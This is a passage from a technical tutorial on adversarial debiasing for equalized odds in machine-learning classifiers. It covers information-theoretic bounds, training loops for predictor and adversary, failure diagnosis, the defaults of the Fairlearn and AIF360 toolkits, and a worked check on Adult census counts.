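"Label 5%" means 5% of all people have the label, and "group 5%" means the smaller group makes up 5% of all people.

The bounds for small groups are wide mostly because the divergence gives those groups little weight. In the earlier example of a 5% group with an approval rate of 20%, against 50% for everyone else, the divergence of 0.0092 nats gives a bound of 31.1 points, close to the true gap of 30. Pinsker's inequality is much looser for rates near zero or one. Two equally large groups with false positive rates of 1% and 4% have a divergence of 0.0049 nats, which gives a bound of 9.9 points when the true gap is 3.

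The limits can be wide for realistic group sizes. In the Adult census test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 24% of people earn more than $50,000, and 15% of them are women. With these shares, an I(Z;Ŷ|Y) of 0.001 nats still allows the true positive rates of women and men to differ by almost 13 percentage points. The limit for false positive rates is 5.2 percentage points.

### A loss that bounds the gap directly

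Madras and colleagues avoid both the square root and the dependence on group size by changing the adversary's loss. Their adversary outputs a number h between 0 and 1 as its guess for Z, and maximises

L(h) = 2 − Σ (average of |h − Z| among people with group z and label y),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of group and label. In these terms, their theorem for any yes-or-no classifier built on the adversary's input is

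max L(h) ≥ |difference in false positive rates| + |difference in false negative rates|.

A short calculation shows why. In group 0 the average error is the average of h, and in group 1 it is one minus the average of h. Substituting these into L gives

L(h) = Σ_y (average of h in group 1 − average of h in group 0),

with both averages taken among people with label y. The best adversary outputs 1 wherever group 1 is relatively more common and 0 elsewhere, so each term becomes the total variation distance between the groups at that label. For the lender's original decisions, the maximum is 0.3 among defaulters plus zero among repayers, which is exactly the gap in error rates. Madras and colleagues point out that an optimal adversary restricted to decisions and labels always gives exactly this gap, so training against it is equivalent to penalising the gap directly.

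Their example shows how an adversary trained with cross-entropy can miss a difference between groups when one group is small. The representation is a single bit, which is 1 for 3.2% of the majority and for 40% of a minority that makes up 5% of people. The adversary gives the minority a probability of 3.2% when the bit is 0 and 40% when it is 1. Both are below one half, so if it has to name a group, it always names the majority, and its guesses show no difference. Their loss gives 0.368, the true difference between the two groups in how often the bit is 1.

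The rounding causes this failure, since the probabilities themselves clearly differ. The adversary's cross-entropy is 0.167 nats, against 0.199 for an adversary that ignores the bit. A developer who trains with cross-entropy should therefore judge the adversary by its loss, because its accuracy is 95% whether or not it uses the bit. Absolute error can be difficult to optimise with gradients, as Madras and colleagues note, and giving each combination equal weight makes the result sensitive to a few people in a rare combination.

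### What a finite fairness weight guarantees

The bounds so far start from a known divergence. For a predictor at the global minimum of the objective, the fairness weight λ limits the divergence in advance. Write L(f) for the prediction loss of a predictor f and I(f) for its I(Z;Ŷ|Y). Let f* minimise L(f) + λ I(f), and let g be the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds. Since I(g) = 0,

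L(f*) + λ I(f*) ≤ L(g).

Rearranging, and using the fact that L(f*) is at least the lowest possible prediction loss L_min, gives

I(f*) ≤ [L(g) − L_min] / λ.

The violation that remains is at most the extra prediction loss of the best equalized odds predictor, divided by λ.

Among the three versions of the lender's model compared earlier, the most accurate has a prediction loss of 0.591 nats and the one that satisfies equalized odds has a loss of 0.625 nats. The difference is 0.034 nats, so with λ = 2 the version that minimises the objective can have a divergence of at most 0.017 nats. Its actual divergence is 0.0061 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.017 nats limits the gap in false positive rates to at most 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 15 points.

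Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed gap requires a λ four times as large. To guarantee a gap of one point in advance, the lender would need a λ of about 1,275, although any λ above about 2.6 already makes the equalized odds version the best of the three. The bound is more useful for understanding how λ works than for choosing its value. If training stops with the objective ε above its minimum, the limit on the divergence rises by ε/λ, and a developer training a neural network normally cannot know ε.

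The fairness term doesn't measure how useful a predictor is. A constant score is independent of everything, so its penalty is zero and its objective is just the prediction loss. In the loan example, the best constant score is 0.4, the overall repayment rate, and its loss is H(Y) = 0.673 nats. The equalized odds version also has zero penalty, and its loss is 0.048 nats lower, so its objective is lower for every λ. In general, a constant score can't be the global minimum if some predictor satisfies equalized odds and has a loss below H(Y).

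Such a predictor may not exist. For the lender that knew only each applicant's group and whether the applicant had a steady income, the only deterministic score that satisfied equalized odds was a constant. Raising λ would push a deterministic model toward giving everyone the same score. A developer should therefore compare the prediction loss with H(Y) before treating a low divergence as a success.

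Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary ends up with no advantage if both models converge. They assume that some setting of the predictor's weights produces a constant output, and argue that the predictor would move toward that setting if doing so raised the adversary's loss. This part of their theory concerns only the adversary's loss, so it does not guarantee that the resulting predictor is accurate.

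### Why fooling a weak adversary proves little

The guarantees above assume the best possible adversary. A weaker one has an extra loss equal to the average KL divergence of its probabilities from the true ones, so

H(Z|Y) − adversary's loss = I(Z;Ŷ|Y) − average KL divergence.

A developer can measure the left side, but it is only a lower bound on I(Z;Ŷ|Y). Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, state the same problem for a wider family of divergences: when a neural network replaces the search over all possible functions, the result is a lower bound. Limiting the gap in error rates requires an upper bound. If an adversary beats H(Z|Y) on fresh data, that is evidence of a violation, but if it fails, the predictor may be fair or the adversary may be weak. (The training procedure of Zhong and Tandon for "equalized odds" also uses only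 people with Y = 1, so even a perfect result would guarantee only equal opportunity.)

Suppose the repayers are divided equally between two groups. Everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.5, while half of group 1 has 0.2 and the other half has 0.8. An adversary that applies logistic regression to the score learns a slope of zero, because the groups have the same average score. Its loss among repayers is 0.693 nats, the same as guessing at random. But a more flexible adversary could identify everyone's group without error. A lender with a threshold of 0.6 would approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Zhang and colleagues note that if the adversary is a linear regression, their argument rules out only a linear relationship between the score and the attribute.

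Zhang and colleagues' own adversary for the Adult data has a less obvious weakness. It sharpens the score into a number s, which can come close to 0 for low scores and 1 for high ones. It then predicts the group from a constant plus a weighted sum of s, sy and s(1 − y), where y is the true label. They expected this adversary to benefit from any violation of equalized odds. But when s is 0, all three inputs are 0, so the adversary can't use the true label of anyone with a very low score.

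The loan example shows the effect if s is 0 for refusals and 1 for approvals. After the lender refuses 24 more defaulters in group 1, its decisions satisfy equalized odds. An adversary that used only the label would then have a loss of 0.607 nats, but the best adversary of this form has a loss of 0.632. If the lender refused everyone, the adversary's loss would rise to 0.693, so training could reward low scores that don't make the decisions fairer. Giving the adversary y as a separate input fixes this. In general, a loss well above H(Z|Y) is a sign that the adversary is inadequate, because any adequate adversary can reach H(Z|Y) by ignoring the score.

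Weak adversaries have misled researchers. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, but a new classifier trained afterwards could still partly recover the attribute from the hidden layer. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) found that adversarial training substantially reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting the attribute from the model's output, but that accuracy remained well above the ideal of 50%.

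### Sampling error and changes in the population

Even a perfect adversary measures the divergence only on the data it receives. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties on the COMPAS data, with gender as the protected attribute. All four methods produced less fair results on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some of the penalties widened this gap, in certain cases doubling it.

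Laakom and colleagues also derive limits on the expected difference. For demographic parity, the limit grows with 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and with how much information the trained model contains about its training examples. For a given total number of people, the sum of fractions is smallest when the groups are equally large. If one group makes up only 5% of a large sample, the sum is about 5.3 times as large as it would be with equal groups. Equalized odds compares the groups within each label, so each comparison uses fewer people.

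*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a corresponding limit on how far I(Z;Ŷ) in the population can differ, on average, from its value in the training sample. The limit is very wide. For yes-or-no decisions, two groups and 10,000 training examples, it is about 0.20 nats even in the most favourable case, where the model contains no information about its training data. With a million examples it is still 0.029 nats, roughly the size of the violation in the lender's original decisions. A developer can learn far more by measuring the gap on data that played no part in training.

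The population may also change after training. Equalized odds depends only on the distribution of scores within each combination of group and label, so it continues to hold when a group grows or its repayment rate changes, as long as those distributions stay the same.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) connects equalized odds to this kind of stability. It considers changes in each group's share of the people with a given label, while the features of people with the same group and label stay the same. The overall rate of yes decisions at label y is

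(1 − π) × (rate in group 0) + π × (rate in group 1),

which is unaffected by π exactly when the two rates are equal. Under the lender's original decisions, the overall false positive rate rises from 40% to 45% if group 1's share of defaulters grows from two thirds to five sixths. Under the decisions that satisfy equalized odds, it stays at 20%.

Changes within a combination of group and label are a more serious problem. If a recession lowers the incomes of repayers mainly in group 1, a model that relies on income will give those repayers lower scores. The two groups' true positive rates will then differ, even if the divergence was low in the old data.

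### High-confidence guarantees through adversarial inference

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, deal with sampling error by testing the finished model on separate data. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. The method, called FRG, then has three stages:

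- It uses most of the data to train a representation that is likely to pass the test.
- It trains an adversary on the same data to predict the protected attribute from that representation.
- It applies the adversary to the remaining data and calculates a confidence limit for the gap between groups in the adversary's yes-or-no outputs.

If the limit is at most ε, the developer can release the representation. Otherwise FRG returns "No Solution Found" and does not try another candidate on the same test data, because with repeated attempts a candidate would eventually pass by luck.

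The main guarantee covers demographic parity for any classifier built on the representation. An appendix extends it to equalized odds when the true labels are available. The developer runs the test separately for people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, and allows a failure probability of δ/2 for each. The chance that either gap exceeds ε undetected is then at most δ.

Luo and colleagues tested the demographic parity version on three datasets, with δ = 0.1 and 20 training runs per setting. FRG kept the gap below ε in at least 90% of the runs. Several earlier methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

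Strict requirements can make predictions as uninformative as those of a constant predictor. On the Adult data, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, no representation passed the test when Luo and colleagues built the least extra caution into the first stage. When they built in the most, every run produced a representation that passed, but income predictions based on it were no better than chance.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary in the test is optimal, so the lower-bound problem remains, and an unfair representation could pass the test if the adversary is weak. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this assumption with the mutual information bound of Gupta and colleagues, but found it too loose to leave a useful representation. Their guarantee also assumes that future data come from the same distribution, and they leave changes in the features or in the protected attribute to later work. A developer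 who deploys a single classifier with a fixed threshold can at least avoid the assumption about the adversary by comparing the groups' error rates directly on held-out data that include labels and group membership.

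## Training the predictor and the adversary

The guarantees of adversarial debiasing assume the best possible adversary, and some also assume the best possible predictor. Training approximates both by adjusting their weights in small steps. Each step uses a gradient, which measures how fast a loss changes as each weight increases.

### The training loop

A developer can train for equalized odds as follows:

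1. Train the predictor on the prediction loss alone.
2. Freeze the predictor and train the adversary until its loss on validation data stops falling.
3. Update the adversary k times, then the predictor once, and repeat.
4. During these rounds, raise the fairness weight λ gradually from zero to its target.
5. Measure the prediction loss and the gaps in error rates on validation data at regular intervals. Save the predictor each time, and stop when neither improves without making the other worse.

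In pseudocode, with W for the predictor's weights and U for the adversary's:

```
train W on the prediction loss
train U on the adversary's loss, with W frozen

for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    lam = lam_target * min(1, t / ramp_length)

    repeat k times:
        draw a batch (x, y, z)
        U = U - step_A * gradient_U adversary_loss(predictor(x), y, z)

    draw a batch (x, y, z)
    g = gradient_W prediction_loss(predictor(x), y)
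    h = gradient_W adversary_loss(predictor(x), y, z)
    W = W - step_P * (g - lam * h)

    every 100 rounds: measure on validation data and save W

return the saved W with the best compromise
```

Zhang and colleagues train both models together from the start, updating each once per round, and do not describe the first two steps. Starting with an ordinary predictor lets the developer test the adversary. If the predictor's error rates differ between groups, the adversary's loss should fall below H(Z|Y). If it doesn't, the adversary is too weak or needs more training.

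The number k matters because the theory assumes that the adversary is always optimal for the current predictor. At the optimum, a small change in the adversary's weights has no first-order effect on its loss, so h is the gradient of H(Z|Ŷ,Y). The predictor's step then reduces the prediction loss plus λ I(Z;Ŷ|Y), as intended. If the adversary lags behind, it is still fitted to an earlier predictor, and its gradient may point in the wrong direction.

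FairLib's *Adversarial Debiasing* documents a setting for k, called adv_steps. To choose a value, a developer can freeze the predictor during training and give the adversary another hundred updates. If the adversary's loss drops noticeably, k is too small. An adversary that takes only a score and a label as input is tiny, so the extra updates take little compute.

An adversary can also be too accurate. *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide for Fairlearn, one of the main fairness toolkits, warns that an adversary trained much better than the predictor may produce gradients close to zero. If the adversary assigns probability D to a person's actual group, the gradient that reaches the predictor is proportional to 1 − D. This is mainly a danger when the adversary takes a hidden layer as input, because it may then identify nearly everyone's group. With a single score, the groups usually overlap,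 so D rarely comes close to one.

Batches must be large enough to contain every combination of group and label. In the Adult test data, 590 of 16,281 people are women who earn more than $50,000. A random batch of 32 people contains no such women about 31% of the time, and it then gives the adversary no information about the true positive rate for women. A batch of 512 contains about 19 on average.

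Many programs replace the separate gradients with a gradient reversal layer between the two models. The layer passes the score to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the predictor, so one pass through the network updates both models. However, this adds g and −λh together before the program can use them separately, which rules out the refinement Zhang and colleagues proposed.

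### The update with a projection

Zhang and colleagues change the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h g − αh,

where proj_h g = (g·h/|h|²) h is the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Removing this part prevents a step that improves prediction from also helping the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's loss, with a strength set by α.

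Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 3), h = (2, 1) and α = 0.5. Then g·h = 5 and |h|² = 5, so the projection of g onto h is (2, 1). The update direction is (1, 3) − (2, 1) − (1, 0.5) = (−2, 1.5). The next table shows the approximate effect of a step of size 0.01.

| Direction | Value | Change in prediction loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (1, 3) | −0.100 | −0.050 |
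| g − αh | (0, 2.5) | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| g − proj_h g | (−1, 2) | −0.050 | 0 |
| g − proj_h g − αh | (−2, 1.5) | −0.025 | +0.025 |

The term −αh alone does not stop the predictor's update from lowering the adversary's loss. Adding the projection makes that loss rise while prediction still improves.

The full update can be written as g − (α + g·h/|h|²)h, which is the ordinary min-max update with a weight that changes at every step. Here the weight is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The projection can also lower the weight, because it removes the component of g along h even when a step against that component would raise the adversary's loss. If h were (−2, −1), a plain prediction step would lower the prediction loss by 0.100 and raise the adversary's loss by 0.050. The full update would lower the prediction loss by only 0.075 and raise the adversary's loss by only 0.025, so it would be worse on both counts.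 A developer can avoid this by applying the projection only when g·h is positive.

The projection also changes the effect of the fairness weight. The ordinary update stops at a compromise where g = λh. After a projection, the remaining part of g is perpendicular to h, so the two cannot cancel, and the predictor keeps moving until h is close to zero. α therefore affects how fast the predictor approaches fairness more than how much unfairness remains. The earlier limit on I(Z;Ŷ|Y) for a given λ does not apply to this update.

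Roh and colleagues dropped the projection from FR-Train because it made training less stable in their experiments. They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that h becomes small as the predictor becomes fairer. Random differences between batches then largely determine the direction of h, so the projection removes an arbitrary part of the prediction gradient.

Zhang and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This can undo the effect of the projection. For example, if h = (1, 2) and the update direction is (−2, 0.5), a plain step raises the adversary's loss, but Adam's first step lowers it because it changes both weights by about the same amount. The ordinary update is simpler and corresponds directly to the min-max objective, so it is the better default.

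### The adversary that Zhang and colleagues used

Zhang and colleagues' adversary for the Adult data, which can't use the true label of people with very low scores, has only five adjustable numbers. It first sharpens the score:

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(ŷ)).

The function σ⁻¹(ŷ) = log[ŷ/(1 − ŷ)] turns a probability into a logit, which can be any number, and σ turns a logit back into a probability. The adversary learns c. When c is 0, s equals the score ŷ. When |c| is 9, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.983 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.017, so s is almost a yes-or-no decision. Without the one added to |c|, the adversary could ignore the score by setting c to zero, which Zhang and colleagues feared would be a local minimum that is hard to leave.

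The adversary then computes a logit for the group,

w₁s + w₂sy + w₃s(1 − y) + b,

with three weights and one intercept b. Zhang and colleagues do not write out the logits it can assign, but these are easy to calculate when c is very large and s is 0 or 1:

| Decision | True label | Inputs s, sy, s(1 − y) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Y = 1 | 1, 1, 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| Yes | Y = 0 | 1, 0, 1 | w₁ + w₃ + b |
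| No | Y = 1 | 0, 0, 0 | b |
| No | Y = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | b |

This adversary gives refused repayers and refused defaulters the same logit, whereas the best adversary needs a separate logit for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. Under the lender's original decisions, group 1 makes up 25% of refused repayers and 56% of refused defaulters, but this adversary must assign both a 50% probability of belonging to group 1. Its lowest possible loss is 0.593 nats, compared with 0.580 for the unrestricted adversary and 0.607 for one that uses only the label. It therefore achieves only about half of the 0.026-nat reduction in loss that the decisions make possible.

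Adding y as a separate input gives refused repayers the logit b + w₄ and refused defaulters the logit b, so the logits for all four combinations of decision and label can differ. This is enough when the predictor outputs decisions. When it outputs scores, a small network with a hidden layer is better, because the logit can only rise or fall steadily with s within each label.

Zhang and colleagues reported that training at first ran into local minima, and that the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The restricted adversary may have contributed. With Ŷ as the decision and very large c, the most it can learn about the group is

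I(Z;Ŷ) + P(Ŷ=1) I(Z;Y|Ŷ=1).

The first term is the demographic parity gap. An unrestricted adversary would add P(Ŷ=0) I(Z;Y|Ŷ=0), and the full sum reaches its minimum under equalized odds. This explanation is incomplete, because in the loan example the restricted adversary still penalizes the original decisions, which satisfy demographic parity, more than the ones that satisfy equalized odds.

"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" increased α during training, setting α = √t at step t and making the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. By step 10,000, α has grown to 100, but the step size has fallen to a ten-thousandth of its initial value. Their product falls as 1/√t, so the adversary's influence on a single step shrinks while its influence relative to the prediction loss grows. With this schedule, the trained model came close to equalized odds on the Adult data.

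### Why training may not reach the optimum

Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns the adversary's loss L_A(W,U), where W and U are again the two models' weights. It assumes that this loss is smooth, convex in U and concave in W. Convexity means that the adversary can't get stuck in a local minimum, and concavity means the same for a predictor that tries to raise the adversary's loss. The proposition also requires three things:

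- Some weights W₀ make the predictor give everyone the same output.
- Some weights U₀ make the adversary ignore that output and do as well as possible without it.
- Training converges to some pair W\*, U\*.

The conclusion is that L_A(W\*,U\*) = L_A(W\*,U₀), which means that the adversary gains nothing from the predictor's output. The proof is a chain of comparisons:

L_A(W\*,U₀) ≥ L_A(W\*,U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀,U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀,U₀) = L_A(W\*,U₀).

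The first step holds because otherwise the adversary would move toward U₀, and the second because otherwise the predictor would move toward W₀. The third holds because U₀ is the best choice against a constant output, and the last because the adversary does not use the output at U₀. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality must be an equality.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions. Concavity fails even for very simple models. If the score is wx and a logistic adversary uses the logit uwx + b, the adversary's loss is convex in w for any fixed nonzero u. The proposition also assumes convergence rather than proving it.

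Training can fail to converge even when the optimum is obvious. Let w be the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same label, and let u be the weight the adversary gives the score. The adversary should raise u when w is positive, and the predictor should lower w when u is positive. Suppose each round sets u to u + 0.5w and then w to w − 0.5u. At w = u = 0, the predictor is fair, the adversary can't improve, and neither model changes. But from w = 1 and u = 0, the gap falls to −0.20 after three rounds and −1.02 after six, then returns to 1.03 after twelve, so the disadvantage keeps switching from one group to the other. If the two models update simultaneously instead of in turn, their distance from the optimum grows by 12% per round.

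Real training usually has some damping, because a large u is costly for the adversary when the groups' scores overlap. For two equally large groups with average scores w and −w and variance σ² within each group, the adversary's loss near the optimum is approximately

log 2 − uw/2 + σ²u²/8.

The last term pulls u back toward zero. If both models update simultaneously with step size η and the prediction loss has no effect, the oscillation dies out only if αη is less than σ². For scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, αη must be below 0.04. This is one reason to let αη approach zero, as Zhang and colleagues do. Updating the models in turn allows larger steps.

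A recent convergence proof identifies an optimum but does not show that training reaches it. In *When Popularity Fails*, Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026) train a recommender system against adversaries that receive its internal representations and the label. Their Proposition 3 states that this game "converges to a stable equilibrium" at which the representation is independent of the protected attribute given the label. The proof derives the best adversary, shows that the resulting divergence is zero under this independence, and notes that both gradients then vanish. The game with w and u also has these properties, yet it never converges.

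The proof has two further gaps. It leaves out the recommendation loss, whose gradient need not be zero at the fair solution and can push the model away from it. It also gives the best adversary's output as 0.5, which is correct only if the groups are equally common within each label. Raj and colleagues say that the equilibrium is only local and that their theory does not strictly guarantee global optimality. The evidence for convergence is that they observed it in practice, with their data and settings.

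### Separate adversaries for each label

When the label has many possible values, the developer must decide how much of the adversary to share across those values. Han and colleagues compared several designs on their two text tasks. All of the adversaries take a hidden layer as input, and the fairness score is 100 minus an average gap in true positive rates.

| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
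|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| No label, larger network | 72.5 | 92.0 | 77.9 | 62.1 |
| Label as an extra input | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared part plus one part per label | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

The larger network did not improve fairness much, so the number of weights does not explain the gains of the last two designs. Simply adding the label to the inputs helped little. Han and colleagues prefer the design with a shared part, which balanced accuracy and fairness better on average, but separate adversaries gave fairer results on the biographies. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

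With a yes-or-no label, training one small adversary per label is easy and keeps the two cases separate. Sharing part of the adversary across labels is more attractive for a task like the biographies, which has 28 occupations, some with only a few hundred training examples, because separate adversaries can't use what the occupations have in common.

Han and colleagues also tried giving rare groups more weight when training the adversary, but this did not improve the compromise in any setting. They applied the weights only to the adversary's updates, not to the penalty on the predictor, so the experiment does not test a fully reweighted objective.

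Only 28% of the biographies had labels for both gender and economic status, the two attributes in that task. Han and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on all examples and the adversary only on those with both labels. A developer with incomplete group data can do the same, although Han and colleagues note that this worsens the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### Recognising and repairing failed training

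The two losses reveal most problems if the developer compares them with H(Y) and H(Z|Y), the lowest losses possible without any features or scores.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss is near H(Y), and almost everyone gets the same decision | The predictor has collapsed to a constant | Return to an earlier saved version and raise λ more slowly or to a lower target |
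| Losses swing, and the disadvantaged group changes | The models overshoot the optimum | Reduce the step sizes or λ, and update the adversary more often |
| Adversary's loss stays at H(Z\|Y) even against an ordinary predictor with unequal error rates | The adversary is too weak or undertrained | Add a hidden layer or more updates |
| Adversary's loss stays well above H(Z\|Y) | The adversary isn't using the label properly | Give it y as a separate input |
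| Approval rates converge but error rates do not | The predictor is drifting toward demographic parity | Check the label input and increase λ during training |

A collapsed predictor is easy to mistake for a success because its fairness penalty is zero. Fairlearn's documentation recommends using small step sizes, possibly decreasing them during training, and checking validation accuracy every few iterations. It also reports that networks with one hidden layer were easier to train than deeper ones on some tabular data.

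In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019) trained models on the records of about 250,000 patients to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease. They alternated updates to the predictor and the adversary, without a projection, and gave the adversary the logit of the score along with the true label. The logit is useful for rare outcomes because risks of 1% and 2% differ by only 0.01 as scores but by 0.70 as logits, and a small network can learn the larger difference more easily. The developer also needs a rule for choosing among the saved predictors.

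For each model they tried 100 random combinations of settings, including λ, both step sizes and spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the adversary's output can change with its input. Among the combinations with an AUC above 0.7, they kept the one whose score distributions were most alike across groups on validation data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has an event gets a higher score than one who does not. The 0.7 minimum excludes collapsed models, whose AUC would be 0.5, but a model just above the minimum can fall below it on new data, as did the model trained for equal treatment of age groups, which had an AUC of 0.694 on the test set.

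Groups with similar score distributions can also have different error rates at the threshold in use. In the model trained for racial equality, the average distance between the groups' score distributions among patients without an event fell from 0.009 to 0.001. But at the 7.5% risk threshold used for prescribing statins, the ratio of the standard deviation of the groups' false positive rates to their mean rose from 0.45 to 0.56. If the threshold is fixed, the selection rule should therefore include the error rates at that threshold.

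### What the toolkits offer

Fairlearn, a Python package, implements the method of Zhang and colleagues, including the projection. Its AdversarialFairnessClassifier targets demographic parity by default, and the developer must set constraints to "equalized_odds" to give the adversary the true label. Other defaults also need attention:

- The batch size is 32, and training passes through the data only once, without shuffling it.
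- The default networks have no hidden layers. For equalized odds, such an adversary has the same slope on the score for every label, so the developer should supply one with a hidden layer.
- The weight α is 1 unless the developer sets another value. To vary it during training, the developer needs a callback, a function that the package runs after every batch. A callback can also stop training.

The default settings can fall far short of demographic parity. In the guide's basic example, a model trained for demographic parity on the Adult data with α = 1 selected 98% of women and 48% of men.

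Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* gives a callback that sets α to 0.3 times the square root of the step number and reduces both models' step sizes by 0.5% after every batch. After 1,000 batches, the step sizes are below 1% of their initial values, so the models barely change from then on. Zhang and colleagues describe a decreasing step size only for the predictor, so the adversary can keep adapting. A developer who copies the example for a longer run should slow the decay, especially for the adversary.

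The callback stops training when the gap in selection rates is below 0.03, accuracy is above 80% and the selection rate is between 1% and 99%. The last condition detects collapse. In the published run, training stopped after 150 batches with a measured gap of 0.0035, but the gap on the test set was 0.033. The callback had measured the gap on data from the training process, so a developer should measure it on separate validation data. For equalized odds, the rule should replace the selection-rate gap with the gaps in true and false positive rates.

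AIF360 (AI Fairness 360) has no setting for the fairness target. In version 0.2.3, the source code gives the adversary the true label and uses the formula of Zhang and colleagues with one intercept, so the target is equalized odds, with the weakness for refused applicants described above. The documentation describes the method as reducing the adversary's ability to determine the protected attribute "from the predictions", which sounds like demographic parity. The default α is a constant 0.1. In the newer interface, setting α to None selects the square-root schedule.

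That version also applies the projection separately to each array of weights, which removes more of the prediction gradient than a single projection would. The intercept of the predictor's output layer is an array with one number, so the projection removes its whole prediction gradient whenever the adversary's gradient is not zero. The intercept is then adjusted only by the adversary's term, and the hidden layer's weights must compensate for any error in it. Fairlearn is the safer starting point for equalized odds because the developer can choose both the target and the adversary's network.

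## Checking a trained classifier, with a worked example

To check a trained classifier, a developer runs it on people whose data was not used to train it or to choose among its saved versions, then compares the results across groups. Zhang and colleagues published enough detail in 2018 for a reader to redo part of this check by hand. They trained one logistic regression with an adversary and one without, and reported complete counts for both on the Adult test set of 16,281 people. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex.

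### Counts and error rates

In the table below, high earners are people who earned more than $50,000. The percentages are false positive rates for low earners and true positive rates for high earners.

| | People | Predicted to be high earners, without adversary | Predicted to be high earners, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low earners | 4,831 | 120 (2.5%) | 313 (6.5%) |
| Men, low earners | 7,604 | 697 (9.2%) | 533 (7.0%) |
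| Women, high earners | 590 | 325 (55.1%) | 327 (55.4%) |
| Men, high earners | 3,256 | 2,062 (63.3%) | 1,840 (56.5%) |

Without the adversary, the false positive rates of men and women differed by 6.7 percentage points and the true positive rates by 8.2 points. With it, the differences were 0.5 and 1.1 points. Correct predictions fell from 14,005 to 13,756, which lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

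Of the 249 additional errors, 191 were in predictions for women, and accuracy for women fell from 92.9% to 89.4%. Accuracy for men fell only from 82.6% to 82.1%, because the model newly missed 222 high earners but mostly offset this with 164 fewer false positives among low earners.

After training, the model correctly classified only two more high-earning women. Training closed most of the gap in true positive rates by correctly classifying fewer high-earning men, and most of the gap in false positive rates by wrongly classifying more low-earning women as high earners. If a lender used the predictions to approve loans, it would approve fewer high-earning men and give more low-earning women loans that they might struggle to repay. If a tax authority used the predictions to choose whom to audit, low-earning women would face more unnecessary audits.

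The change also broke predictive parity, which had nearly held. Without the adversary, 73% of the women and 75% of the men classified as high earners were high earners. With the adversary, the figures were 51% and 78%.

### From the counts to a divergence

The conditional mutual information I(Z;Ŷ|Y) combines both gaps into one number. For each label, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of the overall rate minus the average entropy of the two sexes' rates, with each sex weighted by its share of the people with that label.

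Take low earners without the adversary. Women make up 38.85% of the 12,435 low earners, and the overall false positive rate is 817/12,435, or 6.57%. That rate has an entropy of 0.24238 nats. The women's rate has an entropy of 0.11632 and the men's 0.30637, so the weighted average is

0.3885 × 0.11632 + 0.6115 × 0.30637 = 0.23253.

The divergence is the difference, about 0.0098 nats. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, where rounding accounts for differences in the last digit:

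| | Entropy of overall rate | Average entropy within sexes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners, without adversary | 0.24238 | 0.23253 | 0.00984 |
| High earners, without adversary | 0.66375 | 0.66190 | 0.00184 |
| Low earners, with adversary | 0.24852 | 0.24847 | 0.00005 |
| High earners, with adversary | 0.68508 | 0.68504 | 0.00003 |

Low earners are 76.4% of the test set and high earners 23.6%. Weighting the divergences by these shares gives

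without adversary: 0.7638 × 0.00984 + 0.2362 × 0.00184 = 0.0080 nats

with adversary: 0.7638 × 0.00005 + 0.2362 × 0.00003 = 0.00005 nats.

Low earners account for about 95% of the original violation, even though their gap is smaller in percentage points. This is because there are more of them, and rates of 2.5% and 9.2% are easier to tell apart than rates of 55% and 63%.

Income alone carries I(Z;Y) = 0.025 nats of information about sex, since H(Z) is 0.636 nats and H(Z|Y) is 0.611. The ordinary model's decisions added about a third of that amount. An ideal adversary given those decisions and the true labels would have had a loss of 0.6035 nats, compared with 0.6115 if given only the labels.

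### Turning the divergence into a test

Even if a classifier satisfies equalized odds in the population, the rates in a sample will differ slightly by chance, so the estimated information will almost always be positive. Multiplying it by 2N, where N is the number of people, gives a statistic called G. When equalized odds holds and the sample is large, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are

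number of labels × (groups − 1) × (possible decisions − 1) = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

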